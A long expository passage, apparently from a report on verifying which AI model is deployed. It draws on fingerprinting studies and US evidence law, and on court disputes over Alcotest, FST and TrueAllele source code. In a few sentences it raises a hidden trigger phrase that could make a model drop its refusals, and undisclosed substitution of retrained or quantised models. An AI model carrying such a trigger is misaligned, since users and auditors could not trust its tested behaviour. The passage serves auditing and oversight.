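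Choosing the threshold would be difficult because the enclave and the public service are different hosts, and Bruckner's results show that a change of host alone can change a profile substantially. If possible, the evaluator should record Model K's profile on the ordinary serving equipment as well. It should also record the versions most likely to replace Model K, such as a quantised copy or the cautious variant, to learn whether the questions can distinguish them from Model K. Only the developer can supply these versions.

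A model's profile can also change over time. Parikh retested 14 models between a few weeks and three months after first recording them, and their most common answers were the same for 89% of questions. This suggests that profiles can last for months, but comparing only the most common answers would miss small changes.

A close match is evidence that two models are the same, but not proof, because different models can give similar answers. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from a public Qwen model, about the usual distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh, using different questions, also found that each was the other's nearest match. The simplest explanation may be that Writer built on Qwen, but Parikh cautions that the match shows only that the two answer alike. Related models can also answer differently. One of Nvidia's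 models, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

How much a match should reassure the hospital depends on what the service is likely to be if it isn't the system the evaluator tested. Suppose the hospital is 80% confident, or 4 to 1, that it is the tested system. At Bruckner's equal error rate, the genuine model passes 92.7% of the time and an unrelated one passes 7.3% of the time. If the realistic alternative is an unrelated model, a match raises the hospital's confidence to about 98%, or 51 to 1. If it is a retrained Model K that would pass 80% of the time, a match raises that confidence only to about 82%.

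The questions may detect some retraining even if they are unrelated to what the model was retrained on. Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on computer code and asked it to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. Their test detected the change more than half the time after the model had gone through 1,000 training examples once. Quantisation can be harder to detect without a copy of the weights. Lu and colleagues detected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in at most 17.5% of audits when they relied only on how the agent worked, but in every audit once they added direct probes. The most sensitive of those probes compared the answers with ones from a local copy of the weights, and only Model K's developer has a copy of Model K's weights.

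A matching profile also cannot replace a test of refusals. A filter that blocks harmful requests may have no effect on how a model names a colour, so the hospital could lose the filter without any change in the profile. The evaluator could add some harmful requests to the monthly check, and would need far fewer than in the original evaluation to detect only a large drop in refusals. Out of 100 such requests, a service that still refuses 98% would answer about 2, and one that refuses 80% would answer about 20.

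If the profile no longer matches, the evaluator may not be able to tell why. Xi's procedure for anonymous models lets an auditor report "cannot attribute" instead of naming the nearest candidate. The evaluator could then repeat the full refusal test on the hospital's service, so the hospital would learn the service's current refusal rate even if nobody outside the developer knew which weights were running.

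## How courts prove that a thing is what it is said to be

A hospital that is unsure which model is behind its service has to weigh the evidence by itself. Courts have settled procedures for resolving similar doubts about letters, drugs and computer files. Evidence law calls this authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence govern authentication. Congress enacted the rules in 1975, according to the foreword of the U.S. House's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), and Congress and the Supreme Court have amended them since.

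Suppose a nurse follows Model K's advice, a patient receives a dangerous dose, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital wants the jury to see a saved log of the conversation and the evaluator's report that led it to buy the service. As the party offering these items, the hospital is their *proponent* and has to authenticate each one.

### A low threshold for admission

Rule 901(a), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires the party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what that party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the log is probably genuine. If the nurse testifies that she saved the log and that it matches the conversation she had, the judge will normally admit it, even if the developer insists she is mistaken.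 The jury then hears both sides and may still reject the log.

Admitting an item is different from believing it. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes a yes-or-no decision about whether to admit an item, followed by a judgement of how much weight to give it, which is a matter of degree. The paper proposes that, for an item to be admitted, the evidence should be at least 10 times as likely if the item is authentic as if it is not, though this threshold is not law.

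At Bruckner's error rates, a matching fingerprint would meet that standard if the alternative to Model K were an unrelated model, but not if it were a retrained version of Model K, which usually matches too. But a fixed ratio fits the rule poorly, because what a reasonable jury could find depends on the rest of the evidence. If the chance of authenticity based on the other evidence is 1%, a ratio of 10 raises it to only about 9%, whereas a ratio of 2 is enough to raise a 50% chance to 67%.

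Lawyers also disagree about what the proponent must authenticate. On the usual view, the proponent must offer evidence of whatever facts make the item relevant. Johnson (2025) argues that the rule requires evidence only that the item is what the proponent claims it is. If the hospital offers the report as a test of the March release, it needs some evidence that the March release was running. On Johnson's reading, it could instead offer the report as a test of an endpoint that the developer called the March release, and the evaluator's testimony would be enough. This narrower claim would satisfy Rule 901, but the report might still be excluded if the developer objects that a test of an unidentified model has no bearing on the case.

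### Legal routes and their technical counterparts

Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence, and Rule 902 lists items that need no live witness to authenticate them. Several of these routes resemble methods of identifying a hidden model:

| Route | Example in court | Counterpart for Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Witness with knowledge, 901(b)(1) | A nurse identifies the log she saved | The evaluator's statement |
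| Comparison with a specimen, 901(b)(3) | An expert compares a disputed signature with a genuine one | A behavioural fingerprint |
| Distinctive characteristics, 901(b)(4) | A text message mentions something only the supposed sender knew | Quirks such as token counts |
| Accurate process or system, 901(b)(9) and 902(13) | A technician explains how an X-ray machine produces its images | A hardware report |
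| Certified copy, 902(14) | An examiner certifies that a phone's data and a copy have the same digest | A digest or commitment |

A witness generally must have personal knowledge of what they describe. The evaluator could tell the jury which questions it sent and which answers it received, but not which weights produced them. If it repeated the developer's label to prove the model's identity, it would be offering hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to show that its contents are true. But a party's own statements are usually admissible against it, so a hospital suing the developer could use the label. The label would be much less useful in a dispute between the hospital and a reseller, because the reseller did not make the statement.

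Rule 901(b)(3) requires a comparison to use "an authenticated specimen", as quoted in Indiana University's *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*. A handwriting expert might compare a signature with one that a bank witnessed years before the dispute. A model fingerprint needs an equally trustworthy profile of Model K. However, the evaluator usually records that profile from a model the developer supplies, which may not be the March release.

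Courts consider distinctive characteristics "taken together with all the circumstances", so several weak clues can together authenticate an item. Parikh's case against the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick relied on such clues, and a judge would probably let a jury consider it. The clues are weaker when someone has a reason to fake them, since a provider can instruct a model to call itself anything. They also do little to distinguish the March release of Model K from the May release, which may share all its quirks.

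A hardware report fits the rule on processes well, at least for the digest. An engineer could explain how the chip measures the software and why a false signature is hard to produce. The jury would still need other evidence that the digest belongs to the March release.

The rule on processes also causes confusion because it requires showing that the process "produces an accurate result", which sounds like a test of whether the output is correct. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this wording conflates authentication with reliability, and an October 2025 memo in which the evidence committee's reporter warned that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence. The two are easy to separate for Model K, because the hospital's log can be an authentic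 record of the model's answer even though that answer was dangerously wrong.

### Certificates for machines and copies

Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a written certificate replace the witness who would otherwise explain a machine or a copy. This saves the cost of bringing in a technician to testify about something nobody disputes. A qualified person must sign the certificate, usually under penalty of perjury, and the proponent must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record.

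Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process. In the official note's example, a certificate can establish that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the other side can still object that its figures are unreliable. An evaluator could likewise certify that its testing program produced the figure of 98%, and the developer could accept the certificate but still argue that the program counted empty replies as refusals.

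An enclave's signed report is not such a certificate by itself, because no person signs it. Someone who knows the system, perhaps an engineer at the firm that verified the report, would have to sign a certificate and accept the legal risk if it were false.

Rule 902(14) covers copies that someone has checked by "a process of digital identification", normally by comparing digests. If an examiner certifies a copy of a phone's memory this way, the other side can hire its own examiner to repeat the calculation.

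Outsiders cannot repeat this check when the weights are secret, because they have neither the file the developer loaded for the test nor the one it serves. Even if the developer had published a cryptographic commitment to the weights, outsiders would still need a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave to connect the file to the model's answers.

### Chain of custody

A witness can recognise a gun by its serial number. But for items that look alike or are easy to alter, such as bags of white powder, the proponent usually has to show a chain of custody, which is the record of who held the item, and when, between its collection and its use as evidence. For example, a police officer seals the powder in a bag and signs the label, a clerk logs its arrival at the laboratory, and an analyst notes that the seal is unbroken before opening it. Gaps in the record normally reduce the weight a jury gives the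 evidence rather than keep it out.

A digest works like a serial number that nobody can move to another file. If the weights the developer registered in March have the same digest as the weights an enclave loaded in June, it doesn't matter who held the file in between. The digest therefore replaces the chain of custody as proof that nobody altered the weights, though somebody could still have copied them.

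A model behind an ordinary endpoint is more like the powder. A chain of custody for the evaluator's test would have to record who exported the March release after training, who loaded it onto the test servers, who set the filters, and who could have changed any of this during the test. Only the developer can keep those records. The evaluator can keep the rest by saving each question and answer with the time, publishing a digest of the whole file that evening, and noting who graded what. If the developer later disputes an answer, the evaluator can use the digest to show that nobody has edited the file since it was published.

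Losey, in *From Ships to Silicon*, proposes a checklist for authenticating the output of an AI system in court. The party offering the output would identify the model and version and hand over:

- the configuration, including data sources and safety settings
- logs of prompts, tool calls and filter activity
- the state of the hardware and software
- a declaration by the custodian of these records, tying the output to that configuration.

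Losey is a lawyer writing about what judges might adopt, so no court has to follow the list. Still, the list shows how much a typical evaluation report leaves out. Such a report names the model but seldom includes a declaration from anyone who saw it loaded.

### What a court can do and a reader cannot

The low threshold in Rule 901 makes sense because a trial gives the other side many ways to challenge an item after it is admitted. Before trial, the hospital's lawyers could demand the developer's server logs, question its engineers under oath, and subpoena the evaluator. If they had good reason to doubt the developer's account of the weights, they could ask the judge to let an expert examine the original file under strict confidentiality. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits perjury, which carries up to five years in federal prison.

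Someone reading an evaluation report usually has none of these powers. The hospital can email the evaluator before buying Model K, but the evaluator doesn't have to reply, and its contract with the developer may forbid it to. A reader who applied Rule 901's low standard would be accepting the report on evidence that, in court, would only be enough to let the parties argue over whether it is genuine.

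Courts act after the harm, when the original may already be gone. Federal judges can punish a party that loses electronic files it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the files, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. But the duty to keep files begins only when the party can expect a lawsuit. If Model K's developer routinely deletes old versions after six months and nobody has complained by then, the deletion probably carries no penalty.

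Losey also proposes a *replication hearing*, in which the parties would run the same prompts again, with small variations, and check whether the answers keep the same meaning. This could reveal an unstable system, but it would be a poor way to detect a substituted one. Losey illustrates the test by asking GPT-4o and then GPT-5 to define artificial intelligence in a sentence, and finds the two answers substantially similar even though the models are different. A judge who used his standard to decide whether the hospital had received the tested version could easily approve a substitute.

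### Who has to appear in person

In US criminal cases, a certificate may not be enough, because the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since Crawford v. Washington (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless its author testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine them.

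In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), prosecutors in a drug case offered three sworn certificates stating that the seized substance contained cocaine, but called no analyst to testify. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the certificates could not replace the analysts' testimony. The certificates gave only a result, so the defence did not know which tests the analysts had used or whether interpreting the results had required judgement. Massachusetts argued that the testing was neutral and scientific. The majority answered that an analyst may be incompetent, or may feel pressure to please the police who asked for the test, and that cross-examination can reveal either problem.

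The four dissenters objected that several people contribute to a routine drug test, so it is unclear which of them is the witness. One may prepare the sample, another read the graph, a third calibrate the machine and a fourth sign the certificate. The majority replied that not everyone who touched the sample has to appear. It also approved simple notice-and-demand laws, under which the prosecution announces that it will use a certificate and the defendant must ask for the analyst in time or lose the right to question them. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) discusses adding such a provision to Rule 902(13) for criminal cases.

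In Bullcoming v. New Mexico (2011), the Supreme Court ruled, again by five votes to four, that prosecutors could not introduce an analyst's laboratory report through a colleague who had neither done nor watched the test. The report gave a driver's blood alcohol level as 0.21, but the laboratory had since put the analyst who wrote it on unpaid leave, without saying why. New Mexico's highest court had allowed the colleague to testify instead on the grounds that the analyst merely copied a machine's reading. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that the sample number matched the report, and that he had followed the protocol. His colleague knew the laboratory's procedures but could not answer questions about any of that, or about why the analyst was on leave.

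In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the analyst who had tested the suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so prosecutors called a substitute, who read her notes and report and gave what the state called his own independent opinion. The Supreme Court held that if her statements had to be true to support his opinion, the jury was in effect hearing them as true. It left the state court to decide whether the statements were testimonial. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, reports that lower courts have split over whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it to the jury. Most appear to think the expert may not.

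These rights belong to criminal defendants. The hospital has no such right against an evaluator, even if it sues the developer. This is reasonable because nobody's liberty depends on the hospital's purchase, and evaluators could not do their work if every reader could summon them for questioning.

The reasoning in Bullcoming still applies to evaluation reports. The evaluator is in the substitute analyst's position when it reports which weights were loaded. It may know a lot about how developers normally prepare a test, but it did not load Model K or see anyone do so. An engineer at the developer has that knowledge. A signed statement from this engineer giving the file, the time and the settings would be better evidence than another paragraph from the evaluator, although the engineer has an interest in the result.

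Smith suggests a way to check whether a second evaluator's conclusion is independent. The hospital can ask whether the evaluator would have to withdraw that conclusion if the developer's label turned out to be false.

Secure hardware might reduce the number of people who need to testify. In Bullcoming, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the case did not involve raw machine output without an analyst's statements, and several federal appeals courts have held that such output is not a witness's statement. An enclave's digest is raw output in this sense, but the claim that it belongs to the March release still comes from a person.

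Cross-examination does not always expose invalid evidence. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009) read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution against people whom DNA later cleared. In 82 of them (60%), analysts gave invalid testimony, with conclusions that misstated the data or had no data behind them. The analysts testified in person, but defence lawyers rarely questioned them about the errors and rarely had their own experts. A hospital that won the right to question Model K's evaluator would need someone with enough expertise to ask the right questions.

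### Confident witnesses who are wrong

Courts have learned that a sincere eyewitness can still misidentify what they saw. In 1969 an English court convicted Laszlo Virag of stealing from parking meters and shooting at a police officer, after several witnesses picked him out. One policeman said Virag's face was "imprinted on my brain". Another man had committed the crimes, and Virag received a pardon in 1974.

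In R v Turnbull (1977), the English Court of Appeal told judges how to handle disputed eyewitness identifications. When a case depends substantially on one, the judge must warn the jury to take special care, and explain that a mistaken witness can be convincing and that several witnesses can all be mistaken. The jury should consider how long the witness saw the person, from how far away and in what light, whether the witness had seen the person before, how much time passed before the identification, and whether the witness's first description fits the accused. If the sighting was poor and no other evidence supports the identification, the judge must stop the case.

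The last instruction would be sensible for readers of evaluation reports. If the evaluator could not see which model was loaded, the evaluator's professional certainty should not make up for that, however strong it is. The hospital should look for separate support, such as an enclave's report, or treat the model's identity as unknown.

Early laboratory studies generally found that eyewitnesses' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that confidence is much more informative under good conditions, where highly confident identifications were very accurate. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who does not stand out from the others. The officer running it should not know who the suspect is, and should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness must also state their confidence immediately.

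That accuracy depends partly on how often lineups contain the culprit. Suppose highly confident witnesses are right 95% of the time when half of all lineups contain the culprit. If only one lineup in ten did, the same witnesses would be right about 68% of the time. James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer (2019) are more cautious than Wixted and Wells about using confidence to judge an individual identification, because real conditions vary and are often unknown.

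A witness's later confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because other people can raise it. Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to find him in a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked a photograph was wrong. Some of those people then heard that they had identified the suspect. They remembered being more certain, getting a better view and paying closer attention than those who heard nothing.

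The same effect could influence an evaluator. If it has mild doubts about an endpoint, and an engineer at the developer assures it that everything was in order, those doubts may be missing from a report it writes six weeks later. On the day of the test, the evaluator should write down how it identified the model and how sure it was.

Police lineups also suggest a better way to run a fingerprint check. Comparing the hospital's service with Model K's profile alone is like showing a witness only one suspect. The analyst could instead receive unlabelled profiles of Model K, an older release and a quantised copy, and say which is closest to the service or answer "none of these". Unlike a witness's memory, the saved model answers do not fade, so other analysts can repeat the comparison.

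### Proposed Rule 707

Authentication does not establish that a machine's conclusions are sound. When a human expert testifies in federal court, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules, explains that Rule 702 may not apply if a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. The party might use a Rule 902(13) certificate, or a technician who ran the system but knows nothing about how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard in those cases.

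The rule would not affect the hospital's log, which shows what advice Model K gave the nurse, not whether it was right. The rule would apply if the hospital used Model K to calculate whether a lower dose would have saved the patient and offered the answer to the jury, because a doctor who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702.

The committee published a first version in August 2025. Furman reports that most commenters found its phrase "machine-generated" too broad, and that commenters disagreed over whether a party should ever be allowed to offer such evidence without an expert. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

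Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether organisations independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether those organisations and the opposing party had access to it, for example through research licences. They would also consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which records it keeps, and whether others could reproduce or audit its output. A third-party evaluation of Model K would help to show that it had been independently evaluated. If the evaluator tested only refusals, however, its report would do little to show that the model calculates doses correctly.

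The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, meaning recordings or documents fabricated with AI. To force an inquiry, a party would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that a video was fake. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. A similar rule would suit disputes over swapped models. A hospital's suspicion alone would not oblige Model K's developer to prove anything, but a failed fingerprint check would, and the developer could not meet that burden by repeating the label.

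Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance Rule 707, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the earliest it could take effect was more than three years away. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts who met the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The committee also appeared split over deepfakes, possibly because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

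For now, a party can authenticate an AI system's output with a certificate. It is then up to the opponent to argue that the output is unreliable, which is hard without seeing how the system works.

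## Criminal cases in which the software was withheld

In several American criminal cases, prosecutors have offered results from software whose maker would not show the defence its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Like Model K's hospital, the defendants had to judge a tool by its results and its maker's word, but they, unlike the hospital, could ask a judge to order further disclosure.

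### Breath tests in New Jersey

Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Justice Hoens, 2008) recounts the dispute over the device's code. New Jersey's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hold hearings on the device's reliability. King proposed a protective order, which limits who may see secret material and what they may do with it, and invited Draeger to join the case. Draeger declined and would not disclose the code on any terms. King concluded that he could hold this refusal against the device, but after four months of hearings he found it generally reliable, provided the state made some changes.

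King had to rely on "black box" tests, in which someone gives the machine samples of known alcohol concentration and checks the readings. The New Jersey Supreme Court saw considerable force in the argument that how a machine works hardly matters if it keeps giving the right answer. But when Draeger finally joined the case in 2007, the court sent it back so that the defendants could have the code examined, because their constitutional rights were at stake. The order, *State v. Chun* (2007), required the defendants to pay for the analysis.

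The court wanted one independent software firm to do the work. The two sides could not agree on a firm, so each chose and paid its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

The examination found a programming error that could make the final figure wrong when there was a third breath sample. The Alcotest takes two samples, and takes a third if the first two readings differ too much. The printed report still gave the individual measurements correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the affected results. It also ordered the state to restore a disabled check that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. According to the clerk's summary of the decision, the examination otherwise revealed few actual errors, and the court held that the Alcotest was reliable if the state met the court's conditions.

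Black-box tests could easily have missed the third-sample error. A tester who uses steady samples of known strength will usually get two readings that agree, and the faulty code doesn't run when they do.

Finding a fault also does not guarantee that anyone will repair it. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that lawyers for 20 defendants later accused the state of failing to revise the software as ordered. The court rejected their challenge and again found the test reliable.

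### New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool

When several people have touched a gun, analysts may be unable to separate the mixed DNA on it by eye. Probabilistic genotyping programs instead calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the defendant contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did. They calculate a ratio for each of several places on the DNA, called loci, and multiply the ratios together.

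New York City's medical examiner's office developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge refused to cancel a subpoena for it. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, then examined it. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the program dropped a locus from the calculation, without notifying the user, when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Examiners found no sign of this behaviour in the publications about FST or in its validation materials.

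The rule can overstate the evidence against a defendant, although a locus where nearly everyone fits the mixture usually provides little evidence either way. Suppose the other loci give a combined ratio of 1,000, and at the dropped locus the defendant has a rare variant that is missing from the mixture, which gives a ratio of 0.1. The full calculation would give 100, but the program would report 1,000.

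The New Jersey court concluded that FST had been overestimating the likelihood of guilt. Validation studies may have missed the rule because they tested too little, or because programmers added it later. The court mentions a suggestion that the calculation was in the code after one of the studies, but does not settle the point. The medical examiner's office phased out FST. In 2020, New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the program before admitting its results.

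### TrueAllele in two courts

TrueAllele is a commercial program for the same task, made by Cybergenetics of Pittsburgh. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, the company used it on samples too poor for traditional analysis and identified Corey Pickett as a source of the DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. Prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code.

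Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code under supervision and video surveillance. The expert could view it on a separate computer and take handwritten notes, but would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of confidentiality. According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, the expert could not run the code. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Adams, now Pickett's expert, wanted to run the program, copy short excerpts and consult specialists in other fields. The defence proposed an order that would keep the code from anyone with a stake in competing software and expose violators to civil and criminal penalties.

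The trial judge refused the request, but the appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It ordered access to the code and the development records, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need for such material, and the court found that Pickett had. The court left the trial judge to decide, after the inspection, whether TrueAllele was reliable.

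A New York court had already admitted TrueAllele results without disclosure of the software, at the trial of John Wakefield for strangling a man with an amplifier cord. The state laboratory had calculated that a random person had a 1 in 1,088 chance of fitting the DNA mixture on the back of the victim's collar. TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion from the same data. The two figures measure different things, but TrueAllele's made the DNA evidence sound much stronger.

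New York's highest court upheld the conviction in *People v Wakefield* (2022). Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for four of the seven judges that the defence had not needed the code at the Frye hearing. About 25 validation studies supported the program, and it had given accurate and repeatable results on known samples. The state police laboratory had run two of the studies itself, on mixtures of DNA from up to four people. The majority also rejected Wakefield's claim that the code was a witness he had a right to confront, because Perlin had testified and the defence could question him.

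The other three judges thought the trial judge had been wrong to admit the TrueAllele results, but agreed that Wakefield's conviction should stand, because the remaining evidence was overwhelming. Judge Rivera compared the program to a student who gives the right formula and an answer without showing the work. A teacher can check the student's answer against the correct one, but nobody knows the correct answer for a DNA mixture from a crime scene.

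The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Pickett's lawyers filed a 24-page statement from Adams explaining why he needed the code. Wakefield's lawyers called no expert at the hearing and, according to the majority, never made a proper motion showing a particular need. Rivera pointed out that New York's highest court had not yet decided whether a defendant could get such code under a protective order. But the courts disagree about how far a judge may rely on studies the developer took part in.

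### Validation studies against inspection

Developers argue that a program is reliable if it gives the right answers on known samples. Prosecutors in Pickett's case noted that the guidelines for validating DNA software require testing, not code review. A Pennsylvania court accepted in 2012 that scientists can validate a program without its source code. Cen, Ismael and Zheng write in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the court in Chubbs, a California case, thought published descriptions of TrueAllele's method weakened the defendant's claim to need the code. They object that many possible programs fit such descriptions, and that the differences between them may matter to the case.

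Testing does find faults, and the New Jersey Appellate Division acknowledged that testers rather than code reviewers first detected the errors in STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele. STRmix is a weaker example for the defence than the court suggests. The court said that a coding error produced false results in sixty cases, but its footnote cites a news report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix (2021) also complained that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its program.

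FST is stronger evidence for inspecting code, because people found its hidden rule by reading the code. Testing can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one sample in 1,000, a laboratory that tests 500 random samples has about a 61% chance of never triggering it. It would need about 3,000 samples to reduce that chance to 5%.

The tester also has to recognise a wrong answer. That is fairly easy with a breath-alcohol device, because a laboratory can prepare a sample of known strength. With a DNA program, the laboratory can check that the ratio is high for people whose DNA it put into the mixture and low for others, but it cannot check whether the ratio should be a million or a billion. The appeals court in Pickett's case gave this as a reason to examine the code.

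The defence also objected to who had done the testing. Perlin wrote six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele and advised on the seventh. Rivera gave little weight to the state police laboratory's own studies, because the laboratory had invested time and money in the program. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to want independent tests, but outsiders could run many of those without seeing the code. The better argument for inspecting the code is that some faults are hard to find by testing, whoever does it.

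On this point, Model K's refusal rate is more like a breath test than a DNA ratio. A person can usually read an answer and tell whether the model refused, so testing is good evidence about the kinds of request in the test, but it is poor evidence about rare triggers. If one unusual phrase made Model K answer any request, the evaluator could miss it, just as a tester could miss the Alcotest's third-sample error.

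A test may also cover the wrong cases. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS is a secret program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required a written warning that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The hospital would need a similar warning if many of its patients wrote in Spanish and the evaluator had tested Model K only in English.

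### Trade secrets and protective orders

Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that his code would be valuable to them. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that Cybergenetics had claimed trade secrets in more than ten cases and won every time. It adds that the company had sometimes let defence experts test the program or provided the code under a protective order.

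The defence answered that courts already protect such secrets in lawsuits between competitors. A federal court in California that handles many patent cases has a model order that lets experts print parts of the source code and sets no automatic fine. New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. According to Cen and colleagues, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that secrecy claims can block scrutiny in high-stakes cases, and that courts may accept them without much weighing of constitutional rights.

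Model K's developer would have stronger grounds than TrueAllele's for refusing disclosure. An expert who leaked a page of TrueAllele's code would give a competitor only that page, but leaking the weights file would give away the whole model, and punishing the expert would not get it back. Confidentiality may also be temporary. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained a court order releasing FST's code. A private company might have a better claim to secrecy than a city office, but its lawyers would certainly cite that order as a reason not to hand over the weights.

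These risks justify controlling where the weights go, but they don't justify refusing all examination. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another, so a court can give one side the evidence it needs while the other keeps its most sensitive material. For example, Model K's developer could let an expert run experiments on the weights inside an enclave.

### Reading code and probing weights

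An expert who received Model K's weights would learn less by reading them than Adams learned from FST's code. The 0.97 rule was an instruction that a programmer could read. If training had made Model K drop its caution after a particular phrase, that behaviour could be spread across billions of numbers rather than written as a readable instruction.

The expert could learn much more by experiment, and Adams likewise wanted to run TrueAllele as well as read its code. With the weights on a private machine, the expert could ask the model millions of questions without the developer seeing them, vary a question one word at a time, record the activations, and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. An ordinary endpoint allows only some of these experiments, and the developer can limit the number of questions.

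Much of the service around Model K is ordinary text and code that an expert can read, including the system prompt, the filters, and any rule that passes certain requests to another model. If a programmer had made a filter skip messages longer than 5,000 words, an expert could find that rule much as examiners found the one in FST. The developer could disclose this text and code without revealing the weights. It could also provide counterparts to the records the court ordered in Pickett's case, such as training logs, lists of known faults, and a history of changes to the filters.

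The expert would still need evidence that the inspected version was the one in use. In a DNA case, an expert could run the program on the original data and compare the new ratio with the reported one. But TrueAllele uses random sampling, so even the same version may not give exactly the same ratio twice. Pickett's lawyers claimed that repeated runs could give vastly different ratios. If so, the comparison would reveal little. Language models that choose words at random present a similar problem.

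### Examiners, terms and versions

A neutral examiner can be hard to find. In the Alcotest case, New Jersey's highest court ordered one, but the parties could not agree on whom to use, and a judge had to choose between two firms with different clients. The hospital would do better with an examiner both sides had accepted in advance, or one assigned by a third party, as in the Gujarat pollution trial.

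The terms of access can matter as much as access itself. Cybergenetics offered its code for review, but the appeals court found that its restrictions would have prevented a meaningful inspection. An AI developer could achieve the same effect by letting an evaluator read Model K's filters for one afternoon without running them or keeping notes. A confidentiality agreement should penalize leaks and exclude competitors, but let the examiner run the system, record the results and publicly describe any fault, as long as the description doesn't reveal the secret material around it.

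The easiest lesson to apply is to keep a record of versions. New Jersey's highest court required the Alcotest to print its software version on every report. It also told the state to lock the software so that only Draeger could change the code, and to announce future revisions publicly. TrueAllele's history shows the problems such records prevent. Perlin testified at Wakefield's hearing that his team had "made no effort to preserve" earlier versions, and Rivera found that only one of Perlin's published validation studies named the version it tested. Upturn, a group that filed a brief in Pickett's case, said that the version used on his samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

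Model K's developer could avoid this problem by keeping each tested version, with its filters and settings, and recording the digests. Storing a terabyte of weights costs very little compared with training them.

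## What an evaluation certificate should say, and when it lapses

Even if Model K's developer keeps every tested version, most buyers will read only the evaluation certificate, a short public summary of what the evaluator found. The certificate needs more detail than "Tested and passed", because the same model can get very different results depending on how the evaluator runs and scores the test.

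### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Testing a language model on them requires a harness, the software that shows the model each screen, sends its moves to the game and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

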